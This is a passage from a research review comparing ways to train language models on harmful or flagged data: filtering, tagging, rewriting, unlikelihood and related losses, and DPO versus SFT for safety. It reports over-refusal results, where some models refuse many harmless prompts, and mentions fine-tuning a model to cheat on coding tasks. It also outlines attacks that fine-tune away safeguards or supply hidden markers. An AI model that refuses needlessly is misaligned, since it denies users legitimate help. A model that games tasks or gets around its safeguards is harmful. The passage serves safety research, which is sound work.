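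Deletion alone made the model slightly less safe, which Maini and colleagues attribute to its never having seen unsafe patterns. But their filter kept only text with a score of 0, so it also removed mildly sensitive material, and they warn that this loses factual coverage. A filter that removed only the most harmful pages might have done better.

The large improvements in the middle of the table came from replacing harmful text with rewrites, refusals or lessons, not from keeping it. These results therefore favour replacing harmful text over deleting it. Only the result in the last row depends on the model seeing harmful text with a tag.

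In other tests of the same models, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered versions did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones, and that prompts containing a few worked examples could still break their safety training.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, with models of up to 3 billion weights and 500 billion training tokens. They used the classifier from Maini and colleagues to flag 5.5% of the tokens as harmful. One baseline model trained on everything, and another filtered out the flagged documents by skipping the loss on them. The other models trained on the flagged documents in full, with a short comment inserted in each in which an assistant reflects on the text in light of a written set of values.

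All the models trained with comments resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) better than both baselines, even when the comments were added only in the last stage of pretraining. The models' choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in training improved only when the comments were there from the start. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights and 19 in the larger one.

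The main comparison doesn't show whether the harmful documents themselves helped. Half of the commented text was harmless, and the filtered baseline received no comments, so the benefit could come from the 2.7 billion extra tokens of text stating values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes this explanation more plausible because it reports better alignment from adding synthetic text to an existing corpus, without an obvious need to filter the rest.

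*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) isolates the effect of deletion more cleanly, in a smaller experiment. Researchers removed every toxic sentence from a small corpus, 3.39% of the total. The model's social bias fell significantly, and its general performance fell slightly. Removing the same number of *non-toxic* sentences instead reduced performance just as much but did not reduce bias. The loss in performance was therefore due to having less text, while bias fell because the removed text was toxic. Having a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences avoided the loss in performance but reduced bias much less, possibly because the larger model introduced biases of its own.

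Rewriting worked better when the goal was to make output less toxic. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite only the toxic parts of a text and keep the rest of its meaning. This lowered the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18 in GPT2-XL, an older model. But they continued training existing models on a rewritten collection of hate speech, so the result is only weak evidence about the effects of rewriting a whole pretraining corpus.

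Deletion can also leave too little text to learn from. *Introspective X Training* (2026) compared filtering and tagging mathematical text by quality rather than harm. Training on only the best tier began to hurt performance beyond about 10²¹ arithmetic operations, apparently because the model had run out of new text in that tier and started to overfit. Tagging all the text worked better. A filter for harm usually deletes a much smaller share of the corpus, so developers can often avoid this problem.

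### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering has worked much better at keeping factual knowledge out of models. O'Brien and colleagues trained on 550 billion tokens, and their stricter filter removed any document with at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in the final stage. They replaced the deleted text by repeating some of what remained. When the test scored each possible answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare them and guess, the filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats.

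The effect also survived harmless fine-tuning, as training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles didn't bring the knowledge back. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous text. By contrast, the model that Maini and colleagues pretrained only on the safest text complied with more than two in five unsafe requests after its training on school mathematics.

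Rewriting did not help here, although it had helped with harmful conduct. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model insert false information into biology papers, then added the altered papers to the final stage of training. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on threat questions. The researchers suspect that the altered papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

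Circuit breaking made up for one weakness of filtering by keeping models from using dangerous information that an attacker put in the prompt. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field. In one version, the model could read medical tokens as context but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced those tokens. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights.

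With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's ability in biology for the same loss of medical ability, because it keeps the rest of a document that contains a few medical phrases. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

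The method depends heavily on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. Removing more text with a looser threshold could compensate, but it somewhat reduced general ability.

They also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it barely knows. They fine-tuned the largest models to refuse consumer health questions and answer general requests, then tested them on new examples of both. Models trained with the placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more general requests. Models that processed medical tokens but weren't trained on them refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. Models trained with document filtering did worst, refusing general requests almost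 as often as health questions.

Rathi and Radford think this task is easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is different because insults consist largely of words that also appear in harmless text. In a further test that supports their view, simple classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity separated medical from non-medical text well but struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease.

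### Does exposure help with conduct and removal with knowledge?

Much of this evidence fits O'Brien and colleagues' proposal that exposure helps a model resist harmful conduct, while removal works for precise facts. Their own filtered models still lacked most knowledge of biological threats after long training on the subject, but filtering out harmful text did not give models similarly lasting protection.

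The image generators in *No Safe Dose* (2026) still produced some unsafe images even when trained on none, and the study points to their ability to combine elements of safe images. Language models could similarly produce rude or compliant text by combining words and habits that are harmless separately. Later fine-tuning of the image generators also reduced the benefit of filtering.

Removing toxic text does, however, make a base model less toxic. Korbak and colleagues found this in their comparison, and Li and colleagues' own base models were least toxic when trained on no 4chan text. Exposure to toxic text helped only after a later method was applied, and it helped far more with DPO or steering than with SFT. On this evidence, a developer who plans to release a base model without further training has little reason to keep untagged toxic text.

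*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) challenges the claim about knowledge more directly. The researchers continued pretraining existing models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on biology papers, putting a special marker before each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse hazardous questions, but to answer the same questions correctly whenever the marker appeared. The developer never supplies the marker when the models are in use.

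In an open-ended test, the main 14-billion-parameter model refused 94.7% of hazardous questions after standard refusal training, but it also refused 48.2% of ordinary virology questions. Adding the marked answers reduced refusals to 87.9% of hazardous questions and 30.1% of ordinary virology questions.

To test whether knowledge was responsible, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, with a rank correlation of 0.54. The correlation is moderate and comes from a single model, and the experiment changed what the model learned in fine-tuning, not what it had read in pretraining. Still, the result is some evidence against the idea that exposure is useful only for conduct.

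These results can be reconciled with Rathi and Radford's. Their models had to separate medicine from everything else, and unfamiliarity was a good enough signal for that. Lee and colleagues required a much finer distinction, between hazardous and ordinary virology, of the kind that filtered models had trouble making. How fine the distinction is may therefore matter as much as whether the target is conduct or knowledge.

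The choice also depends on whether an attacker has the model's weights. Lee and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the weights private and controls the marker. Someone with the weights could supply the marker or train the refusals away, and then only a model that never learned the facts offers much protection. For a private model that must help virologists, keeping and marking the knowledge may be better.

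### How far the results apply to fine-tuning data

Most decisions about flagged responses come after pretraining, when the model is already fluent and the datasets are far smaller. Korbak and colleagues tested part of this difference by pretraining normally and applying their methods only at the end. On personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start, 0.0018 when used only for the last 1.6 billion tokens, and 0.0023 when used only for about the last 300 million. Even the shorter run was about a tenth of all training, a much larger share than fine-tuning usually is.

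Tags first introduced in fine-tuning have another drawback. For about 100 million tokens, which is more than many fine-tuning datasets contain, the models got worse both in general ability and at avoiding unwanted text. Maini and colleagues found a similar gap when they used warning tags only in instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for tags in pretraining. The late comments that worked against jailbreaks in Minder and colleagues' study are a partial exception, but they were added at the end of pretraining, to about 10% of all the documents.

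The results for penalties are harder to apply to fine-tuning. The model already predicts many words with confidence when fine-tuning begins, so an unlikelihood loss changes it strongly from the first step and could damage its language ability faster. But fine-tuning is short, and a developer can penalize a small set of carefully checked responses instead of every sentence above a very low threshold. The poor LAMBADA result is a reason to measure language ability during such training, but developers can't use it to predict how much ability a fine-tuned model would lose.

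Filtering should do less damage to a model in fine-tuning than it did in pretraining. Korbak and colleagues' filtered models had to be trained repeatedly on the remaining documents to reach a fixed amount of training text, whereas deleting a flagged answer from a fine-tuning set removes very little of the model's total training text.

The argument from exposure applies least well to fine-tuning. A model pretrained on ordinary web text has already been trained on plenty of abuse, so deleting a flagged response from its fine-tuning data doesn't leave it unable to recognize abuse. The 10% dose in Li and colleagues' experiment was forum text used before any assistant training, so it isn't a recommended share of harmful answers for an SFT dataset, where each answer directly shows how the assistant should reply. Their DPO results matter more for fine-tuning because they suggest that the same preference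 data can work much better or worse depending on the pretraining data.

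## Fine-tuning on negative examples without a preferred partner

Many flagged responses reach a developer without a better answer attached, because a user only clicked thumbs-down or a classifier only flagged the reply in a log. If the compliant answer about the former partner's email account arrived this way, the developer could use it as a negative example only with a loss that doesn't need a better response to compare it with.

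Researchers have proposed several losses since 2019 for training on negative examples that have no preferred partner. These losses differ mainly in where they move the probability taken from the negative examples, and almost all of the successful ones bring in acceptable text in some other way.

### Repetition and contradiction

Welleck and colleagues developed unlikelihood training to reduce repetitive text. When they trained a model on Wikipedia articles, 44% of the four-word sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in human text. They first penalised words that had already appeared in the context. They then fine-tuned the model for 1,500 updates, about half of which penalised repeated sequences in its own output while the rest continued the earlier training. Repeats fell from 44% to 5.8% when the model always chose the most likely next word. With beam search, which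 compares several candidate continuations, they fell from 52% to 1.3%.

This reduced fluency only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 25.6 to 26.7, and the model predicted the next word as accurately as before. Crowdworkers found its continuations more natural than the original model's in 82% of comparisons.

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the penalty to whole sentences. They fine-tuned a dialogue model with the ordinary loss on about 310,000 consistent replies, and with unlikelihood on every token of 110,000 replies that contradicted an earlier statement. Given a neutral reply and a contradiction, the original model gave the neutral reply a higher probability only 18% of the time, compared with 78% after fine-tuning. The perplexity of contradictions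 rose from 12.5 to 248.9, so the typical token's probability fell from about 8% to about 0.4%. On ordinary dialogue, perplexity rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

The model also learned to use context. After a speaker said they did not like running, it gave "I love running" a perplexity of 227 and "I despise running" a perplexity of 9. When the speaker said they did like running, the pattern reversed. A safety penalty also needs to depend on context, because a sentence that is harmful in one conversation may be fine in another.

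The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, and some consistent replies also became less likely. These perplexity figures are for sentences the researchers supplied, so they don't measure how often the model contradicted itself when writing freely. Both experiments left language ability largely intact, whereas unlikelihood pretraining on loosely flagged toxic text did not. The damage from that pretraining is therefore more likely to have come from the loose flagging than from the loss itself.

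### Contrasting the bad token with a likely alternative

Unlikelihood doesn't specify which token should replace the penalised one. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, let the model propose a replacement. At each token of a flagged response, their method (CRINGE) takes the model's likeliest next tokens, leaves out the flagged one, and samples one of the others in proportion to its probability. It then compares the two logits:

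loss = log(1 + exp(flagged token's logit − sampled token's logit))

A step on this loss lowers the flagged token's logit, raises the sampled token's logit by the same amount, and leaves the others unchanged. The size of the gradient on each of these two logits equals the flagged token's share of the two tokens' combined probability, so it shrinks as the flagged token becomes less likely relative to the sampled one. Acceptable responses in the same dataset receive the ordinary loss.

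In the earlier toy model, where a refusal has a probability of 0.60 and the harmful start 0.30, the method samples the refusal six times out of seven. One step of size 1 then raises the refusal's probability to 0.73. But if a second harmful start has a probability of 0.60 and the refusal only 0.10, the method usually raises the probability of the second harmful start. The total probability of a harmful start then rises from 0.900 to 0.913, while it falls to 0.778 when the method samples the refusal. On average, the step lowers the total only slightly, to 0.894. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a model good enough to offer reasonable alternatives.

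Repeating the process can correct some of these mistakes. After the first round of training, the model answers the training prompts again, a classifier labels the new answers, and the researchers add them to the dataset for another round. If the model has switched from one harmful way of starting an answer to another, the classifier may flag the new one.

In their safety experiment, Adolphs and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot with 400 million weights and tested it on toxic messages. They also used F1, a measure of word overlap, to check how closely its replies matched human ones in ordinary conversation.

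| Method | Replies classified as safe | F1 in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 15.9 |
| Choosing among candidate replies with a classifier | 74.6% | 15.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, repeated | 99.9% | 16.6 |

The 99.9% is too high, because the classifier that scored the test had also labelled the new training replies. CRINGE also did better on a separate toxicity scorer, Perspective API. But the table compares it with the starting model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the safe examples alone. A reply rated "safe" could still be odd. The CRINGE model responded to one obscene message by expressing sympathy, asking whether the user had any pets and mentioning its cat.

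CRINGE had a much smaller advantage on data that resembles thumbs-down feedback. The data consisted of about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of a chatbot's replies as good or bad. The starting model had an average F1 of 14.9 against human-approved replies, compared with 17.5 after unlikelihood training and 17.8 after CRINGE training.

### Limiting the change to the flagged tokens

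A developer may want to remove one behaviour from a model and leave the others unchanged. *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training* (Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi, 2024) defines what the model should do after such a change. Where an annotator has flagged a token, the target is the original model's distribution with that token's probability set to zero and the others scaled up in proportion. Everywhere else, the target is the original distribution.

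Training reduces the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the model and this target. The target's probabilities come from a frozen copy of the original model. The order in which probabilities are set to zero doesn't affect the target, so the developer can add newly discovered problems later.

The researchers tested the method on a model with 220 million weights that replies to online comments. A classifier found toxic words in 8.2% of its replies. The table compares versions that removed at least three quarters of this toxicity. BLEU measures how much of the original replies' wording survived, on a scale up to 100. The last two columns show the number of obvious errors in the test replies.

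| Method | Toxic replies | BLEU | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100 | 16 | 4 |
| Reversed SFT, with ordinary loss on other tokens | 1.8% | 13.6 | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood, with ordinary loss on other tokens | 1.7% | 37.1 | 23 | 1,122 |
| Targeted negative training, least toxic variant | 1.0% | 60.2 | 21 | 3 |

Unlikelihood training removed the toxic words but put stray question marks in about 5% of replies. When the researchers dropped the ordinary loss on the other tokens, the model wrote only broken text after a few training steps. This is strong evidence against using the simpler penalties alone.

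In experiments on summarising news articles, the same researchers found that training on filtered data could also change a model's writing well beyond the intended correction. Deleting a summary also removes its harmless sentences. This weakens the argument that deletion has predictable effects, at least when the flagged texts make up a large share of a small dataset.

Targeted negative training needs someone to mark the exact tokens where a response goes wrong. This is easy for an insult but harder for polite instructions that are harmful only because of who asked for them. The method can also make similar bad words more common if nobody flags them, since they receive a share of the probability taken from the flagged words. In a larger model with a billion weights, it was better than older penalties at removing false statements from summaries only up to a reduction of about half. Past that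 point it struggled to remove more, while the older penalties could remove more but produced many more obvious errors.

### A separate model for the harmful text

Another way to protect the main model is to train a different one on the harmful text. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combine a main model with an "expert" trained on desirable text and an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. When the system generates text, it adds the expert's logits to the main model's and subtracts the anti-expert's, with a constant α to control the strength:

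new probability ∝ main probability × (expert probability / anti-expert probability)^α

Suppose the main model gives an insult a probability of 0.30 and a polite word 0.70. The expert gives them 0.10 and 0.90, and the anti-expert 0.60 and 0.40. With α set to 1, the insult's probability falls to about 0.03. A comma that gets the same probability from both small models keeps its original weight, so common words aren't suppressed as they are by a penalty on a whole response. Pei and colleagues use a similar comparison in their training remedy.

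Liu and colleagues report that DExperts detoxified text better than earlier methods of controlling generation, in both automatic and human evaluations. Small experts could steer the much larger GPT-3 because the method works on the main model's output. The anti-expert learns harmful text by ordinary imitation, but the developer never trains the main model on that text and can adjust or remove the correction at any time.

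An attacker with the main model's weights can remove DExperts just as easily. The developer also has to run extra models for every token and store one trained to produce toxic text. DExperts therefore suits a hosted service better than a model whose weights the developer plans to release.

### Penalties that fade

Reversed SFT keeps pushing at nearly full strength after the model has stopped producing the unwanted text. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, fixed this by taking the DPO loss and dropping the chosen response:

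loss = (2/β) × log(1 + [P(response) / P_ref(response)]^β)

The gradient is the reversed-SFT gradient multiplied by a weight:

weight = 2 × P(response)^β / [P(response)^β + P_ref(response)^β]

The weight starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it falls to 0.24 when the response's log-probability has dropped by 20, and to 0.013 after a drop of 50. As β approaches zero, the method becomes reversed SFT. For a simple classifier, the researchers prove that reversed SFT moves the parameters away from their starting point at a steady rate, while under negative preference optimization the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

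*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes the method's stability to its loss having a lower bound. That can't be the whole explanation, because the unlikelihood loss also has a lower bound and still ruined the comment-reply model when used without ordinary training.

The researchers developed the method for *unlearning*, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on questions about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of the authors. They used a statistical test to compare the resulting model with one that had never seen those authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

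Reversed SFT soon produced gibberish. Even when the task was to forget only 1% of the authors, its forgetting score peaked at the sixth training step and then collapsed. At 10%, only negative preference optimization combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed the test while preserving most of the model's general ability. With more weight on the remaining authors, this combination could make the model forget 50% or even 90%.

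The ordinary training improved forgetting as well as general ability, up to a point. The researchers suggest that this training preserves the form of an answer while the penalty removes the facts. The resulting model gave fluent but false answers about the forgotten authors. That may be acceptable for private biographical data, but for the email request the equivalent would be fluent instructions that don't work, and a developer would want a refusal instead.

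*Kahneman–Tversky optimization* (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, uses both desirable and undesirable responses but doesn't pair them. *MR-Align* (2025), which applies KTO to factual accuracy in reasoning models, describes how the method scores each response by r, the logarithm of its probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss compares r with a baseline, z. For an undesirable response it is

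loss = λ × [1 − σ(β × (z − r))]

The constant λ can be set separately for good and bad responses, which helps when flagged ones are rare. The gradient is largest when r is near the baseline and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. If a flagged response becomes much more likely during training, perhaps because it resembles many good ones, KTO mostly stops lowering its probability. This limits the damage from a wrong flag but may also leave a harmful answer in place.

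*KTO* (2024) reports results as good as or better than methods that need pairs, and concludes that no single loss is best for every setting. KTO seems poorly suited to unlearning. In the experiment with invented authors, it failed the forgetting test both when the model had to forget 5% of the authors and when it had to forget 10%, with or without ordinary training on the remaining authors.

### Penalising harmful responses against the model's own answers

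Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, tested penalties directly on harmful answers. They argue that the "preferred" responses in human preference data are often barely less harmful than the rejected ones, and that some are toxic. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization, therefore discards the preferred responses and has the model generate its own. The loss widens the gap between the average of these generated answers and the harmful one:

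loss = −log σ(β × average of log[P(own answer) / P_ref(own answer)] − α × log[P(harmful) / P_ref(harmful)])

Averaging over 11 answers dilutes the effect of any bad one. The half of the loss that covers harmful answers works much as in negative preference optimization, with a weight that shrinks as the gap grows. The other half raises the probability of complete, fluent answers, which gives the model an alternative to the harmful ones.

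Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on about 14,000 prompts. Separate reward models scored the results for harmfulness, where lower is better, and helpfulness, where higher is better. Neither scale has natural units.

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Reversed SFT on the harmful responses | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| SFT on the human-preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 |
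| Harmful responses only, with a fading penalty | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| Full method, but with no moral instructions when generating answers | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| Full method | −4.27 | −13.17 |

The third and fourth rows come closest to a direct comparison between deleting harmful responses and penalising them. A developer who deletes the rejected responses can still run SFT on the preferred ones. The penalty, which has the same form as negative preference optimization, reduced harmfulness more than SFT did, but it also reduced helpfulness more. SFT lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 38.6 to 33.2, while the full method left it unchanged. Deletion might have done better with cleaner preferred responses.

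After reversed SFT, harmfulness, helpfulness and the MMLU score all stayed close to those of the original model, which doesn't look like the catastrophic unlearning that Duan and colleagues describe. The training seems to have changed the model very little, perhaps because the researchers made it gentle enough to keep the model from producing gibberish.

The researchers prompted the model to behave ethically when it generated the comparison answers. Without those instructions, the method barely improved on the original model and did worse than using no generated answers. An unaligned model's own answers are often harmful, so raising their probability cancels much of the benefit of the penalty. Although people labelled only the harmful responses, the method still needed positive guidance, which the prompts supplied.

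With that guidance, it scored better than DPO did on the same data (−2.97). Two human annotators also judged its answers to 200 prompts more harmless than those of a DPO model trained on the full dataset, and about as helpful. The reward model that produced the harmfulness scores was trained on the same family of safety data, so the human ratings are a useful check on them.

### Recent results from mathematical reasoning

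Much of the work from 2026 concerns mathematics, where researchers can check answers automatically. Pei and colleagues trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to avoid reasoning that a "careless reasoner" prompt would encourage, without using any correct solutions. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.3, 7.5 and 6.0 percentage points respectively. Pei and colleagues attribute the larger gains in the two bigger models to the better descriptions those models generated of what to avoid.

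A developer could try the same approach with a prompt that encourages harmful compliance, penalising only the tokens that the prompt makes more likely. But a model that hasn't learned to refuse may have no good alternative to those tokens, whereas a model that is capable at mathematics often has one. Pei and colleagues also added a small term that keeps the model close to its original predictions, so even their method doesn't rely on the penalty alone.

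The choice of negative examples matters too. Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, then used them as rejected responses in DPO. Of the sources of negative examples they tested, only this one consistently improved on reinforcement learning alone across three models. If the same holds for safety, a plausible, polite answer that helps with something harmful may be a more useful negative example than an obvious threat.

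### Are prohibitions easier to learn than preferences?

In *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) offers a general explanation for why negative training works. Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can capture what makes one answer better than another, because that depends on the user, the purpose and many interacting qualities. Errors and safety violations, in Cheng's view, are separate, checkable and stable. Each new prohibition removes some bad answers without bringing back any that an earlier one removed, until almost everything left is acceptable. Preference training, by contrast, can teach a model to flatter users, because people often prefer answers that agree with them.

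Cheng's paper contains no new experiments, and the methods it cites rely less exclusively on negative examples than it suggests. KTO also trains on desirable responses. Distributional dispreference optimization performed well only when the model also trained on answers it had written when given moral instructions, and negative preference optimization worked best when combined with ordinary training on other data. In the reasoning experiments, the models could often already produce correct solutions. These results show that penalizing bad responses can be very useful when the model has good alternatives, which is a narrower claim than Cheng's.

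Cheng's picture of accumulating prohibitions describes a list of rules better than training. A rule against helping people break into accounts covers every wording of such help, but a flagged answer is a single example, and the model may not generalise from it. Training can also undo an earlier prohibition, because penalising one harmful start can make another more likely, as in the toy model. Targeted negative training comes closer to Cheng's picture because its target doesn't depend on the order of the flags, but in experiments models only approximate that target.

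Some safety violations depend on context. Password-reset instructions are helpful to an account's owner but harmful when given to the owner's former partner. Prohibitions can conflict, as when one forbids detailed advice about drug doses and another forbids withholding urgent safety information. A model can also avoid breaking any rule against harmful content by refusing every request. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may need positive examples, and proposes using prohibitions mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

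Some of Duan and colleagues' results support this more modest proposal. When they used GPT-4o to select better self-generated answers for a smaller model, harmfulness hardly changed (from −15.13 to −15.35), but helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. Good examples mattered most for helpfulness, which Cheng says prohibitions can't teach. But both versions had acceptable answers to learn from, so the comparison doesn't show that prohibitions alone would have made the model safe.

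## Preference pairs with the harmful response as the rejected one

Some flagged answers come with an acceptable answer to the same prompt, so a developer can use the two as a DPO pair. The developer could also delete the flagged answer and run SFT on the acceptable one, which is simpler and doesn't penalize any answer. Keeping the flagged answer makes sense only if the model learns something from the pair that it wouldn't learn from the acceptable answer alone.

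### What the rejected response adds to helpfulness

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests this by varying one response in the pair at a time. The researchers started from an SFT version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. They gathered five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. The table gives scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests with another model's answers. The last two columns are for two public datasets.

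| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 19.6 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 | 19.2 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 20.9 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 17.4 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 17.0 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 15.2 |

Changing the rejected response moved the UltraFeedback score only between 33.6 and 36.5 when the chosen response was the best one. Improving the chosen response raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5 when the rejected response was the worst one. In a separate experiment, widening the quality gap without changing the chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

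SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses, with no rejected responses, scored 35.8. DPO with fixed chosen responses and freshly sampled rejected ones scored 37.6. On this test, the model could therefore get nearly all of the improvement from the preferred responses alone.

On the other benchmarks, DPO, which also trains on the rejected response, did better than SFT. DPO on the best and worst UltraFeedback responses scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, while SFT on the best responses scored 57.1. DPO was also about three points ahead on general knowledge and on following instructions. The paper doesn't discuss this difference, but of its five tests, TruthfulQA comes closest to measuring whether a model avoids unwanted responses.

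The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. When the researchers made 10% of the data on-policy, using rejected responses the model had written itself, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. When the chosen responses were poor, the same change added only about two points. Flagged responses often come from the developer's own model, so this result mildly supports keeping them.

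None of these experiments measured harm. Their rejected responses were just answers that a reward model scored lower, whereas in a preference pair for a harmful request, one response refuses and the other complies.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider the rejected response much more important. They removed every response from a preference dataset that was generated by a model about as strong as the ones they wanted to train, or stronger. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, because the model was imitating weaker ones. DPO on the same pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

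A simpler experiment shows how this can happen. A model averaged 5.9 bold headings per response before training and 4.4 after SFT on responses with three headings. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it averaged 81.1, and almost every word was a heading. When both responses in a pair had three headings, the average barely changed. The model learned the direction of the difference between the responses and went far past the chosen one. In safety training, this could help a developer whose example refusals are mediocre, but it also suggests that pairs can teach a model to refuse more without teaching it how much to refuse.

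The two studies can be compared fairly directly, since both trained the same Tülu model. Geng and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter model's answers as the chosen responses and a 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers as the rejected ones, and the Tülu model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. The 3-billion-parameter model scores only 17.8, so imitation can't explain the gain. Across 21 datasets, widening the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses helped only until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale. Improving the chosen responses helped little once they matched the trained model's own level.

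The two studies reach different conclusions about how good the chosen response must be, but both suggest that making an already poor rejected response worse has little benefit.

### Comparing SFT and DPO on safety

Fine-tuning a model to cheat on coding tasks can also make it behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Emergent Alignment*, Kolář (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on such a task and had a frozen copy of the model judge whether its outputs were ethical. Kolář used the outputs that failed as rejected responses, paired them with ethical alternatives, and added the DPO loss on these pairs to the ordinary training loss, at a tenth of the ordinary loss's weight.

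A larger model scored the model trained with the DPO loss at 91 for alignment, compared with 85 without it, and the model learned to cheat on code just as well. Kolář reports that attempts to steer the model with SFT alone, without negative examples, failed, but he gives this one sentence and no figures, so it's impossible to tell how badly SFT failed or whether better examples would have made it work. Steering the model's internal activity also worked, scoring 90 in the same comparison.

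In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in Hausa, a West African language. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 safe responses that people had corrected, then ran DPO with harmful responses as the rejected ones. They scored quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Untrained | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
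|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 9.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Helpfulness on harmless prompts | 0.256 | 0.180 | 0.255 |
| Language quality of refusals | 0.021 | 0.238 | 0.023 |
| Language quality on harmless prompts | 0.165 | 0.203 | 0.143 |

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model how to refuse in fluent Hausa, while DPO teaches it when to refuse. But DPO may have just undone most of the SFT, since the model after DPO was close to the untrained one on every measure. The experiment can't show whether DPO made the model safer, because every version refused all 500 harmful prompts. The untrained model did so largely because it couldn't write much Hausa.

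The same kind of pairs moved different models in opposite directions in Arabic. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. They then ran DPO on 10,000 pairs with a refusal chosen over a harmful answer and 10,000 with a helpful answer chosen over an unnecessary refusal.

| Model | Harmless refused, SFT | Harmless refused, DPO | Harmful refused, SFT | Harmful refused, DPO |
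|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 92.4% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 3B | 22.6% | 17.9% | 92.8% | 86.1% |
| ALLaM 7B | 16.5% | 16.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% |
| Llama 8B | 22.0% | 31.3% | 92.8% | 96.2% |

After DPO, three models refused fewer harmful and harmless prompts, while Llama refused more of both. For Qwen 7B, the drop in harmless-prompt refusals might justify the drop in harmful-prompt refusals. ALLaM refused four percentage points fewer harmful prompts, but its refusals of harmless prompts barely fell. The pairs that favoured helpful answers may have outweighed the others in the first three models, but that wouldn't explain why Llama refused more. The method was also fragile, since two Llama runs that differed in the nominal order of the data had refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8% on harmless prompts.

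When Zbib and colleagues used SFT to train five models only on refusals, three were refusing more than 80% of harmless prompts by the tenth training step, and the other two by the thirtieth. Adding helpful answers to the training data fixed this without any harmful text.

### Perfect training scores and no change in behaviour

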